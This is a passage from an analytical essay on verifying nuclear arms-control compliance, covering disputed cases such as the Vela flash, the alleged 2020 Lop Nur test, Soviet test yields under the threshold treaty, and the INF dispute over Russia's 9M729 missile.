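This time, though, the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed more for the second flash than they should have if the source was far away. A White House panel under the engineer Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Many analysts in the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories thought it was a bomb of a few kilotons,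 citing underwater sounds that hydrophones had picked up at about the right time. American aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright strengthened the case for a bomb with a new analysis of the underwater sounds and of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep.

The flash was probably a bomb, but nobody has established whose. A ship from almost any nuclear-armed state could have been there. Suspicion has fallen mainly on Israel, possibly with South African help. Both had joined the 1963 treaty against explosions in the atmosphere, so a test by either would have violated it. Neither has admitted involvement, and the United States never formally accused either.

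The White House also had little to gain from certainty, because naming Israel would have brought pressure to punish a close partner. Critics of the Ruina panel have long suspected that the meteoroid theory was politically convenient. Outsiders could not easily settle the argument because only one government could fully interpret the satellite signal.

### The Kara Sea tremor of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.3 in the Russian Arctic. American intelligence had noticed activity at Russia's test site on the islands of Novaya Zemlya, and some officials suspected a secret nuclear test, less than a year after Russia had signed the comprehensive test ban. The United States asked Russia to explain, and newspapers reported the suspicion before the end of the month. Russia replied that the tremor was an earthquake.

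University seismologists used the arrival times to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor followed from the same area about four hours later, as an aftershock would. In November the CIA accepted outside experts' advice that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity on Novaya Zemlya.

The suspicion had arisen because activity at a test site made a test seem more likely, and a tremor of uncertain location then looked like confirmation. A more accurate location showed that the two were unrelated. Foreign scientists could establish this with recordings from other countries, so Russia did not have to open the site to clear its name. Open data thus protected an accused government as well as the states that rely on the ban.

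### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

In 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) reported that independent experts cited the Kara Sea error as a reason for caution.

On 6 February, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the comprehensive test ban. DiNanno added that China had concealed its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off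 a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the waves that pass into the rock.

Five days later, China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that America would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno had mentioned this just before discussing China.

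The accusation also came more than five years after the event. The State Department had expressed concern about Lop Nur since 2019, but, as The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* pointed out, its annual compliance reports had never listed the event. Rodgers and Bermudez suggested a possible reason for the delay in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. Between 2021 and 2023, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn how hidden nuclear tests would appear on instruments, and the results may have helped its analysts reinterpret the older data. This explanation is speculative, and the earlier silence proves little by itself, since governments sometimes keep quiet about violations they know of.

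DiNanno gave no time or magnitude, but his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave both on 17 February, in remarks transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Yeaw said the monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and he considered the recording inconsistent with an earthquake or with mining charges fired in sequence.

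The Vienna organisation issued two different statements. On the day of DiNanno's speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. After Yeaw had given the exact minute, Floyd confirmed in the second statement, CTBTO (2026), that the network had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart. He said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and that these events were far below that level. He added that nobody could confidently assess their cause "with this data alone".

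The two statements are compatible, because a network can detect a tremor without identifying its cause. North Korea's first test produced about 22 times as much ground motion as a magnitude 2.75 tremor. China's last ten tests at Lop Nur, between 1990 and 1996, had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the weakest produced about 140 times as much ground motion as a magnitude 2.75 tremor.

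The location is also uncertain. Floyd gave approximate coordinates for both events, which are about 60 kilometres apart and roughly 100 kilometres from where China set off its underground tests before 1996. These gaps may be entirely due to error. Makanchi is more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, and at that range a one-degree error in the waves' estimated direction shifts the estimated source by at least 12 kilometres.

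NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear testing, independently detected the 9:18 signal. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which suggests an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when the evidence comes from one good station. Earthquakes send out shear waves unevenly, and a single station may be where few of them arrive. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge. Its head of verification, Ben Dando, said in an interview for *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) that if the event was an ordinary underground explosion, its energy was perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. If China had muffled it, the yield could have been hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton.

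Christopher Wright, who had argued that the Vela event was a nuclear explosion, was more sceptical about the alleged Chinese test. He told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have caused the shaking (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026). He saw nothing in the published information that proved the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear or that it happened at the Chinese test site.

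*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, took the charge more seriously but conceded that the evidence was inconclusive. It described the two events as explosions, though Yeaw himself spoke of one, and suggested that the second signal could have come from a cavity collapsing after a muffled test. A collapse would fit the 12-second gap, but so would closely spaced earthquakes.

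The SWP paper also estimated the yield at 200 to 400 tonnes by multiplying a State Department figure of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling. It then argued that such a large yield pointed to a nuclear device. This reasoning is close to circular, because the multiplication is justified only if somebody had set out to hide an explosion, which is the main thing the argument is supposed to establish. Without the multiplication, the yield is 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives could easily produce.

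Even a real explosion at the test site might have been legal. Under the usual reading, the treaty forbids only explosions with a self-sustaining chain reaction, so weapons laboratories may use chemical explosives to compress plutonium as long as no such reaction starts. The United States has carried out 34 of these "subcritical" experiments in Nevada since 1992. Rodgers and Bermudez noted that the treaty text contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test. Applying the yes-or-no rule therefore depends on whether a chain reaction sustained itself, and for the smallest experiments, seismometers hundreds of kilometres away cannot show that.

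Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes. This is weak evidence against a test because the site is large, the alleged explosion could have taken place elsewhere, and a small one deep in a tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface. Later images show new tunnels and drilling, but these are at most evidence that China may be preparing to test, not that it tested in 2020.

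In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*, another seismologist, Kitov (2026), searched the network's recordings for events that the official bulletin had missed. He slid the recordings of known events along new data and looked for matching shapes. This method can detect signals too weak for ordinary detection, because a known shape is easier to distinguish from noise. Kitov used 76 known events as templates to search three days of data, from 21 to 23 June, for an area slightly larger than France. He did not yet know the alleged time of the test.

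The search found 30 events. The official bulletin had listed only one of them, a magnitude 3.9 tremor more than an hour after the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which is about noon to 9 p.m. in Xinjiang. Kitov took this as a sign that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. Human analysts had not checked the list, and he did not link any of the events to the American accusation.

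Kitov's result matters mainly for the false-alarm rate. Very small events are common in the region, although most of those he found were in places with a history of such activity, not around the test site. The event occurred at 9:18 GMT, which is mid-afternoon in Xinjiang, when most blasting is done. That timing is also consistent with a nuclear test, since weapons crews work in the daytime too.

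Better evidence probably exists. China's earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers and keeps most of the data from foreigners. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings that could help settle the matter. The United States may also have other intelligence, such as intercepted conversations or air samples. When a Japanese reporter asked whether the American conclusion rested on more than circumstantial evidence, Yeaw repeated the time, the station and the magnitude and declined to say more. Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that on 23 February he presented what he called new, declassified details in Geneva, but SWP still found the public evidence inconclusive in August.

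China's silence should only slightly raise the estimated chance of a violation. The SWP paper argued that if China did not respond openly, there would be strong grounds for concluding that it had tested. China does have a motive to test, since it has conducted only 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and is rapidly enlarging its arsenal. It also declined an American invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. But governments guard their weapons sites whether or not they are cheating, and China was already secretive about Lop Nur before 2020.

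Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that American officials had quietly been talking to China about its growing arsenal amid doubts over its compliance. As of early December, neither government has published evidence that settles what happened.

### Explosions too small to identify

The United States is also trying to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions. On 30 September its nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast, in a tunnel, imitated a muffled nuclear test of the kind the United States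 accuses China of conducting. The results may make the next suspicious tremor easier to identify, and perhaps help interpret the old recording from Makanchi, but they cannot supply recordings from stations that registered nothing in 2020.

The 500-tonne threshold varies by location. The network can detect smaller explosions at old test sites, where analysts can use recordings of earlier explosions as templates. Liang cites a 2020 estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that this could lower the detection limit at such sites to a few tonnes or less. Analysts would still have to identify what they had detected, as the 2020 event showed. Muffling adds to the difficulty because it can make an explosion well above the threshold look like one far below it.

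On-site inspection could help with small events. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious tremor for fresh underground cavities and leaking gas. No current monitoring system can detect tests of every yield. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks on monitoring that would include this ability, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*.

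How easily monitors can prove a violation of the comprehensive test ban therefore depends on the size of the explosion and whether it was muffled. A state that explodes a kiloton underground without muffling it can expect dozens of countries to have the evidence within hours. If it explodes only a few tonnes, or successfully muffles a larger device, it has a good chance of denying the test credibly, even though the treaty forbids all of these explosions in the same sentence.

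Rodgers and Bermudez suggested that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers might agree to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. The rule would then forbid only explosions that the network can identify. But a state accused of exceeding the limit could admit the explosion and dispute its yield.

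## The 150-kiloton limit: certain explosions, disputed yields

For more than a decade, the Soviet Union admitted setting off nuclear explosions but disputed their size. It set off about 278 underground between 1976, when both superpowers began observing the 150-kiloton limit, and 1990, when the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force. Seismometers around the world recorded the large ones. The United States knew where they had happened and who was responsible, but it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the agreement because it thought some of them exceeded the limit.

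### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield, seismologists first work out the explosion's magnitude from the strength of its compressional waves, averaged over many stations. They then apply a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield, and they differ from one test site to another. These are published values for Nevada and for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan:

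| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

The same bomb therefore registers 0.4 magnitude units higher at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada. An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 465 kilotons and mistake a legal test for a gross violation.

The difference arises in the Earth's mantle. Nevada lies above rock so hot that some of it may be molten, and this rock absorbs much of the energy of the waves passing through it. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so the waves come out stronger. Seismologists call the resulting gap in magnitude the site bias. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, a small bias causes a large error in yield:

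estimated yield ÷ true yield = 10^(uncorrected bias ÷ b)

With *b* at 0.75, an uncorrected bias of 0.35 multiplies the estimate by 10^0.467, or about 2.9.

The United States had seen this happen with one of its own bombs. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot above cold rock on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a history of the dispute.

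In the 1970s, though, American seismologists had no reliable constants for Semipalatinsk, because they did not know the yields of Soviet tests. The treaty's negotiators had foreseen this problem and required each side to disclose the yields of two past explosions from every geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalled in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that this exchange would take place only on ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the United States did not get the data that would have improved the measurements.

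### The correction of 1977

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Washington complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. By early 1985, Washington had sent Moscow 13 such inquiries and received eight.

In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the Soviet magnitudes needed a correction for site bias. Van der Vink and Paine wrote that the advisers recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made the United States unlikely to miss a violation but much more likely to see one where there was none.

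The correction was 0.2 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the true bias at Semipalatinsk was about 0.45, which would have left 0.25 uncorrected. In their version of the formula, *b* is 0.8, so the remaining error would double the estimated yield, making a legal 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 300 kilotons.

Critics of the treaty thought the correction had been too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, described the correction as a way of excusing Soviet cheating. According to the paper, the Carter White House ordered a new method in 1977 that cut the yield estimates roughly in half, which brought the tests within the limit. The paper reports that within a year the Soviet Union nearly doubled its yields and again appeared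 to be far over the limit, and that 15 tests between 1978 and 1984 looked substantially larger than 150 kilotons.

The doubling was the critics' best evidence. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through much the same rock, so the bias affects both equally and cancels out when they are compared. If the tests of 1976 to 1978 had been at the limit, the later ones must have been at about 300 kilotons. If the later tests were legal, the Soviet Union had tested at half the limit in its first years under the treaty. The Heritage Foundation found this hard to believe of a government that usually pushed agreements to their limits, especially one with new missile warheads to develop.

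In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet testing was a "likely violation" of the treaty. The report, quoted in Michael Krepon's *Joint Verification Experiments* on Arms Control Wonk, conceded that the evidence was ambiguous and that the government had "been unable to reach a definitive conclusion". The administration repeated the charge for years. Asked in 1988 to explain it, the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But measurements that imprecise could not prove a violation either.

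### What the surface waves showed

Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defence analyst, replied to the accusation by estimating yields from a second kind of seismic wave. Rayleigh waves roll along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada, so one formula works for explosions in hard rock almost anywhere. The two men estimated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from both these surface waves and compressional waves. With no correction for bias, the compressional waves gave yields three to four times larger. A correction of 0.2 was too small to make the estimates agree. They agreed with a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet site in the Arctic, and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A separate method based on the travel times of waves also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

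American intelligence on Soviet missiles provided a check independent of seismology. Analysts believed that the warheads deployed in the mid-1970s had yields between 300 and 600 kilotons. Before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union carried out five very similar large tests at Novaya Zemlya. The official correction put their yields at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead, while a correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500, within the range for deployed warheads. This comparison assumes that the Soviet Union tested those warheads at full yield, which is plausible but unproven.

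Yield estimates depended heavily on the correction applied to the magnitude. The largest Soviet tests after 1978 had magnitudes of about 6.2, which nobody disputed. Evernden and Marsh's formula converts that to about 630 kilotons with no correction, 355 with the official correction of 0.2, 230 with 0.35 and 173 with 0.45.

Even the lowest of these figures is above 150. They calculated that the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, and suspected that the excess came from small errors in the formula or peculiarities of the rock. They thought the Soviet Union would have gained nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their evidence was strong against tests of 300 kilotons, but it could not exclude tests 20 or 30 kilotons over the limit.

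The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) included another set of estimates, by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues. Using a bias of 0.35 and evidently a somewhat different conversion, they put the six largest Semipalatinsk tests of 1976 to 1986 between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Random error puts some estimates above the limit even when every test is legal. Depending on the method, around ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, and so did about as many American tests when analysts treated them the same way. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. One of these studies was by Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious motive to excuse Soviet testing.

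The critics' remaining argument was the sudden rise in yields. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this argument assumed the Soviet Union was already testing at the limit in 1976 and 1977. Testing at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the later increase might have come from moving large tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Neither explanation was proved, but a rise from well below the limit up to the limit would have been legal.

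Outsiders could not repeat the government's calculation because its values for *a* and *b* were classified. British seismologists, who worked closely with the Americans, also estimated lower Soviet yields than the Americans did. According to Ifft, these "yield wars" went on for years before American officials accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

### How accurate each method was

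American officials usually described seismic estimates of Soviet yields as uncertain by a factor of two. That figure applied to estimates based only on compressional waves from an uncalibrated test site. The Office of Technology Assessment gave uncertainty figures for the alternative methods, all at the 95 per cent confidence level except the radiochemical figure, for which it stated no level. The last column shows what each figure would mean for an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons.

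| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Compressional waves, uncalibrated Soviet site | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Compressional waves, Nevada | 1.45 | 103–218 kt |
| Waves trapped in the crust, Nevada | 1.74 | 86–261 kt |
| Seismic moment, from surface waves, Nevada | 2.13 | 70–320 kt |
| All three seismic methods combined, Nevada | 1.33 | 113–200 kt |
| Combined methods, uncalibrated Soviet site | 1.5–1.6 | about 95–240 kt |
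| Combined methods, calibrated Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| CORRTEX, a cable near the bomb | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| Radiochemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 | 136–165 kt |

Combining methods makes yield estimates more precise because the methods' random errors are independent, so an underestimate from one kind of wave often offsets an overestimate from another. Two independent methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two have a combined uncertainty of a factor of 1.6, and three have a factor of 1.5. Averaging does not reduce site bias, which only an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site could remove.

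The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave. CORRTEX also infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. For an explosion near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the holes changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

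CORRTEX requires foreigners with equipment at the test site before each explosion, so it cannot measure secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine concluded that opponents of further limits had used the verification dispute to cause that delay. The critics still had a reasonable objection to the original treaty, which did not allow the United States to check the two yields that Moscow would have supplied for calibration. False figures could have made every later Soviet test look smaller. A measurement with American instruments would meet that objection.

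### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Krepon credits this with prompting the American and Soviet governments to arrange their own measurements later.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Both teams took measurements with cables near the bomb, and distant seismometers recorded the explosions too.

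For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated a yield of 113 kilotons from compressional and surface waves, using calibration curves that seismologists had worked out beforehand. According to press reports, the on-site cable measurements gave about 115 kilotons for the American team and 122 for the Soviet team. If the 1977 correction had been right and the seismologists' larger one wrong, the cables should have shown a yield closer to 180 kilotons.

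The American test caused some embarrassment because CORRTEX reportedly measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency announced that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. That was fair given CORRTEX's uncertainty factor of 1.3, and Soviet tests with similar estimates deserved the same treatment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in 2005 that the explosion had really been 180 kilotons, so the yield remained open to dispute even though both countries had measured it on site.

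The experiment was also relevant to older accusations, because seismologists could compare recordings of past Semipalatinsk tests with those of an explosion whose yield both sides had measured. The comparison was imperfect, since the rock varies within the site and one explosion calibrates only the area around it. The US government also refused to publish the official yield, or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier tests, although a Soviet minister reportedly had no objection.

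In 1989 a Soviet journal provided more evidence by publishing the yields of many past explosions. Ringdal (1989) compared such figures with seismic waves recorded in Norway and found that the waves could give very accurate estimates of yield. For the four recent tests that van der Vink and Paine plotted, the recordings and the Soviet figures agreed to within a factor of 1.3. The Soviets supplied these yields themselves, but they would have found it difficult to invent figures that matched recordings held abroad.

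In February 1990 the Bush administration's first compliance report dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. This left open whether the tests had in fact exceeded it or the evidence had been misinterpreted. Ifft wrote much later that he still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had done so by accident. Joint measurement had made violations at twice the limit hard to believe, but small ones were still possible, and the treaty's allowance for slight, unintended breaches excused some of those.

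### Ratification

The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990. Each had to announce all its tests in advance. The other government could measure any explosion above 50 kilotons with a cable, inspect the site of any above 35, and record selected tests at three seismic stations in the testing country. Panofsky, in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, judged the arrangements adequate but expensive, since they cost a significant fraction of what the tests did. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

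Soviet teams monitored two American explosions under the new rules before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never monitored a Soviet one, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

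## The 9M729 missile: a dispute over range, 2013 to 2025

Washington and Moscow narrowed their argument over yields by measuring each other's explosions. They never did anything similar for the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. A cruise missile is like a small pilotless aircraft, with wings and an engine that runs all the way to the target. The two governments eventually agreed that Russia had built the missile and launched it from vehicles on land, but not on how far it could fly.

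### The range rule and the test exception

The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) banned both countries from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, or launchers for them. Missiles carried by ships, submarines and aircraft were legal at any range.

For a new ballistic missile, which coasts to its target after its engines burn out, "range" meant the longest distance it had flown in a test. For a cruise missile, it meant the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the Earth's surface. A cruise missile that could carry enough fuel to fly 500 kilometres could therefore violate the treaty even if it had never flown that far.

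This definition stopped a country from making a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only over short distances, but it also made violations harder to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that cruise missiles can turn in flight or come down well short of their maximum range, which also varies with altitude and route. One observed flight therefore shows only that a missile can fly at least that far. To estimate its maximum range, analysts also need to know its weight and how much fuel it holds.

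The ballistic rule was easier to apply but could be exploited. Russia flew its RS-26 ballistic missile about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012 and then tested it twice at a range of 2,050 kilometres. Because one flight had exceeded 5,500 kilometres, the missile fell outside the treaty. Several observers suspected that Russia intended it for targets within the banned range, but the United States did not declare the missile a violation.

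The treaty also had a testing exception, which let a country launch a long-range cruise missile from land if it did not intend to base the missile on the ground. Navies and air forces often test new missiles from land because it is cheaper and easier to collect data there. The launcher had to be fixed in place at a test site, used only for tests, and different in appearance from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

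### Two kinds of test flight

The fullest official account of the American case is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement Coats gave to reporters in November 2018. He said Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of test flights by 2015. Russia first flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, he said, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

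Each kind of flight could look legal by itself. The long flights would have been allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and the short ones for a short-range army missile. Together they revealed a violation only if both launchers had fired the same missile. In that case, the long flights showed how far it could go, and the short flights showed that Russia meant to use it on land. The test exception would not have applied, so the long flights would have been illegal too.

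Coats did not explain how American analysts knew the missiles were the same. The Novator design bureau, which developed the 9M729, was working on several similar cruise missiles at the time and testing them from the same site. Coats thought Russia had counted on this parallel work to hide the violation. The treaty said little about how to tell one cruise missile from another, so Russia could claim the two launchers had fired different models.

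Attribution was never in doubt, since the tests took place at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The other four conditions depended on different pieces of evidence:

| Evidence described by the United States | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Long flights from a fixed launcher | Detection of a missile that could exceed 500 km | Whether the rule applied, since a naval missile would be legal |
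| Short flights from a mobile launcher | Identification of a ground-launched missile | Whether its range was forbidden |
| The finding that both launchers fired the same missile | Identification of a long-range ground-launched missile, to which the rule applied | Public proof, since the supporting evidence stayed secret |
| Deployment with army units | Identification of a weapon in service on land | Whether its range was forbidden |

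If American intelligence was right about the third item, the US government had everything it needed to show a violation except public proof. Everyone else had to take the government's word on that item, without which both series of tests appeared legal.

### The accusation, 2008 to 2019

The United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile, but did not know that it was ground-launched. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that Russia could have been developing a legal missile for ships or aircraft. Officials did not learn that the missile was ground-launched until later in the test series. They mentioned their concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014.

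In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia had violated its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" such a missile, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014). The department did not name the missile or give its evidence. Many outside experts first suspected the 9M728, or R-500, a cruise missile for the Russian army's Iskander launchers, but American officials ruled it out. Others wondered whether Russia had simply tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher.

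Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, named the 9M729 on Arms Control Wonk (2015), two years before the US government did. He argued that the violation was more than a technicality because the missile had an army designation and, according to the State Department, its own launcher. He compared it to the ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, an American naval cruise missile. The treaty had required the United States to destroy that version.

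Officials who spoke to the press in 2015 put the missile's "assessed range" at between 300 and 3,400 miles. These figures were the limits of the range the treaty banned, converted into miles, rather than an estimate for this missile. The public learned that Washington thought the missile illegal, but not how far it could fly.

The treaty's joint commission met about the dispute in November 2016, more than two years after the public charge, but made no progress. Russia reportedly deployed the missile the following month, and General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017. The United States disclosed the missile's designator, "9M729", in late November 2017. A second commission meeting that December ended with a statement that both sides still valued the treaty, but they did not agree about the missile.

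On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing the violation and China's absence from the treaty. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in "material breach" on 4 December. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply. Germany and other allies had pressed him to allow a last attempt at diplomacy because they feared a new arms race in Europe, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018).

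The attempt failed, and both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019. It ended on 2 August, six months after the United States gave formal notice. In announcing the suspension, the White House (2019) said there had been more than 30 meetings with Russia in nearly six years.

### Russia's defence

For several years Russia denied any violation and complained that the United States had given it no details it could respond to. In June 2015 its foreign ministry called the charge "completely false", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. The State Department replied in 2017 that it had given Russia more than enough information to identify the missile, including the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests.

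After Washington published the missile's name, Moscow acknowledged that the missile existed and defended its range. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an improved Iskander missile. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian armed forces showed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés. They said the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728 because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. They also said the engine and fuel tank were practically unchanged, so the heavier 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, compared with 490 for the 9M728. A Russian general added that no surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had exceeded the treaty's limit. It was unclear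 whether he was including naval missiles fired from land, so his statement may not have contradicted Coats directly.

American and NATO officials stayed away from the display, which they called a publicity exercise. They also pointed out that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister on the ground.

Eight days earlier, at talks in Geneva, Russia had reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range. In exchange, the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, who led the American delegation, said that an inspection would not allow the United States to "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

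Thompson had a point, because Russia could have fitted the inspected missile with a smaller tank or put less fuel in it for a demonstration flight. But inspectors who measured the tank and engine could at least have checked the Russian explanation against the intelligence they already had. By turning down the offer, the United States also made it easier for Russia to present itself as the more open party.

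### Russia's countercharges

Russia made three accusations of its own. One concerned the target missiles that the United States fires to test its missile defences. Some used engines from retired long-range missiles, and one type, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. The United States replied that these were research boosters, not weapons, and that the treaty permitted such boosters under certain conditions.

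Another complaint concerned armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered ground-launched ones that delivered weapons. Read literally, this describes an armed drone quite well. The United States answered that a drone, unlike a missile, comes back and can fly again, which is a sensible distinction but not one found in the treaty's definition.

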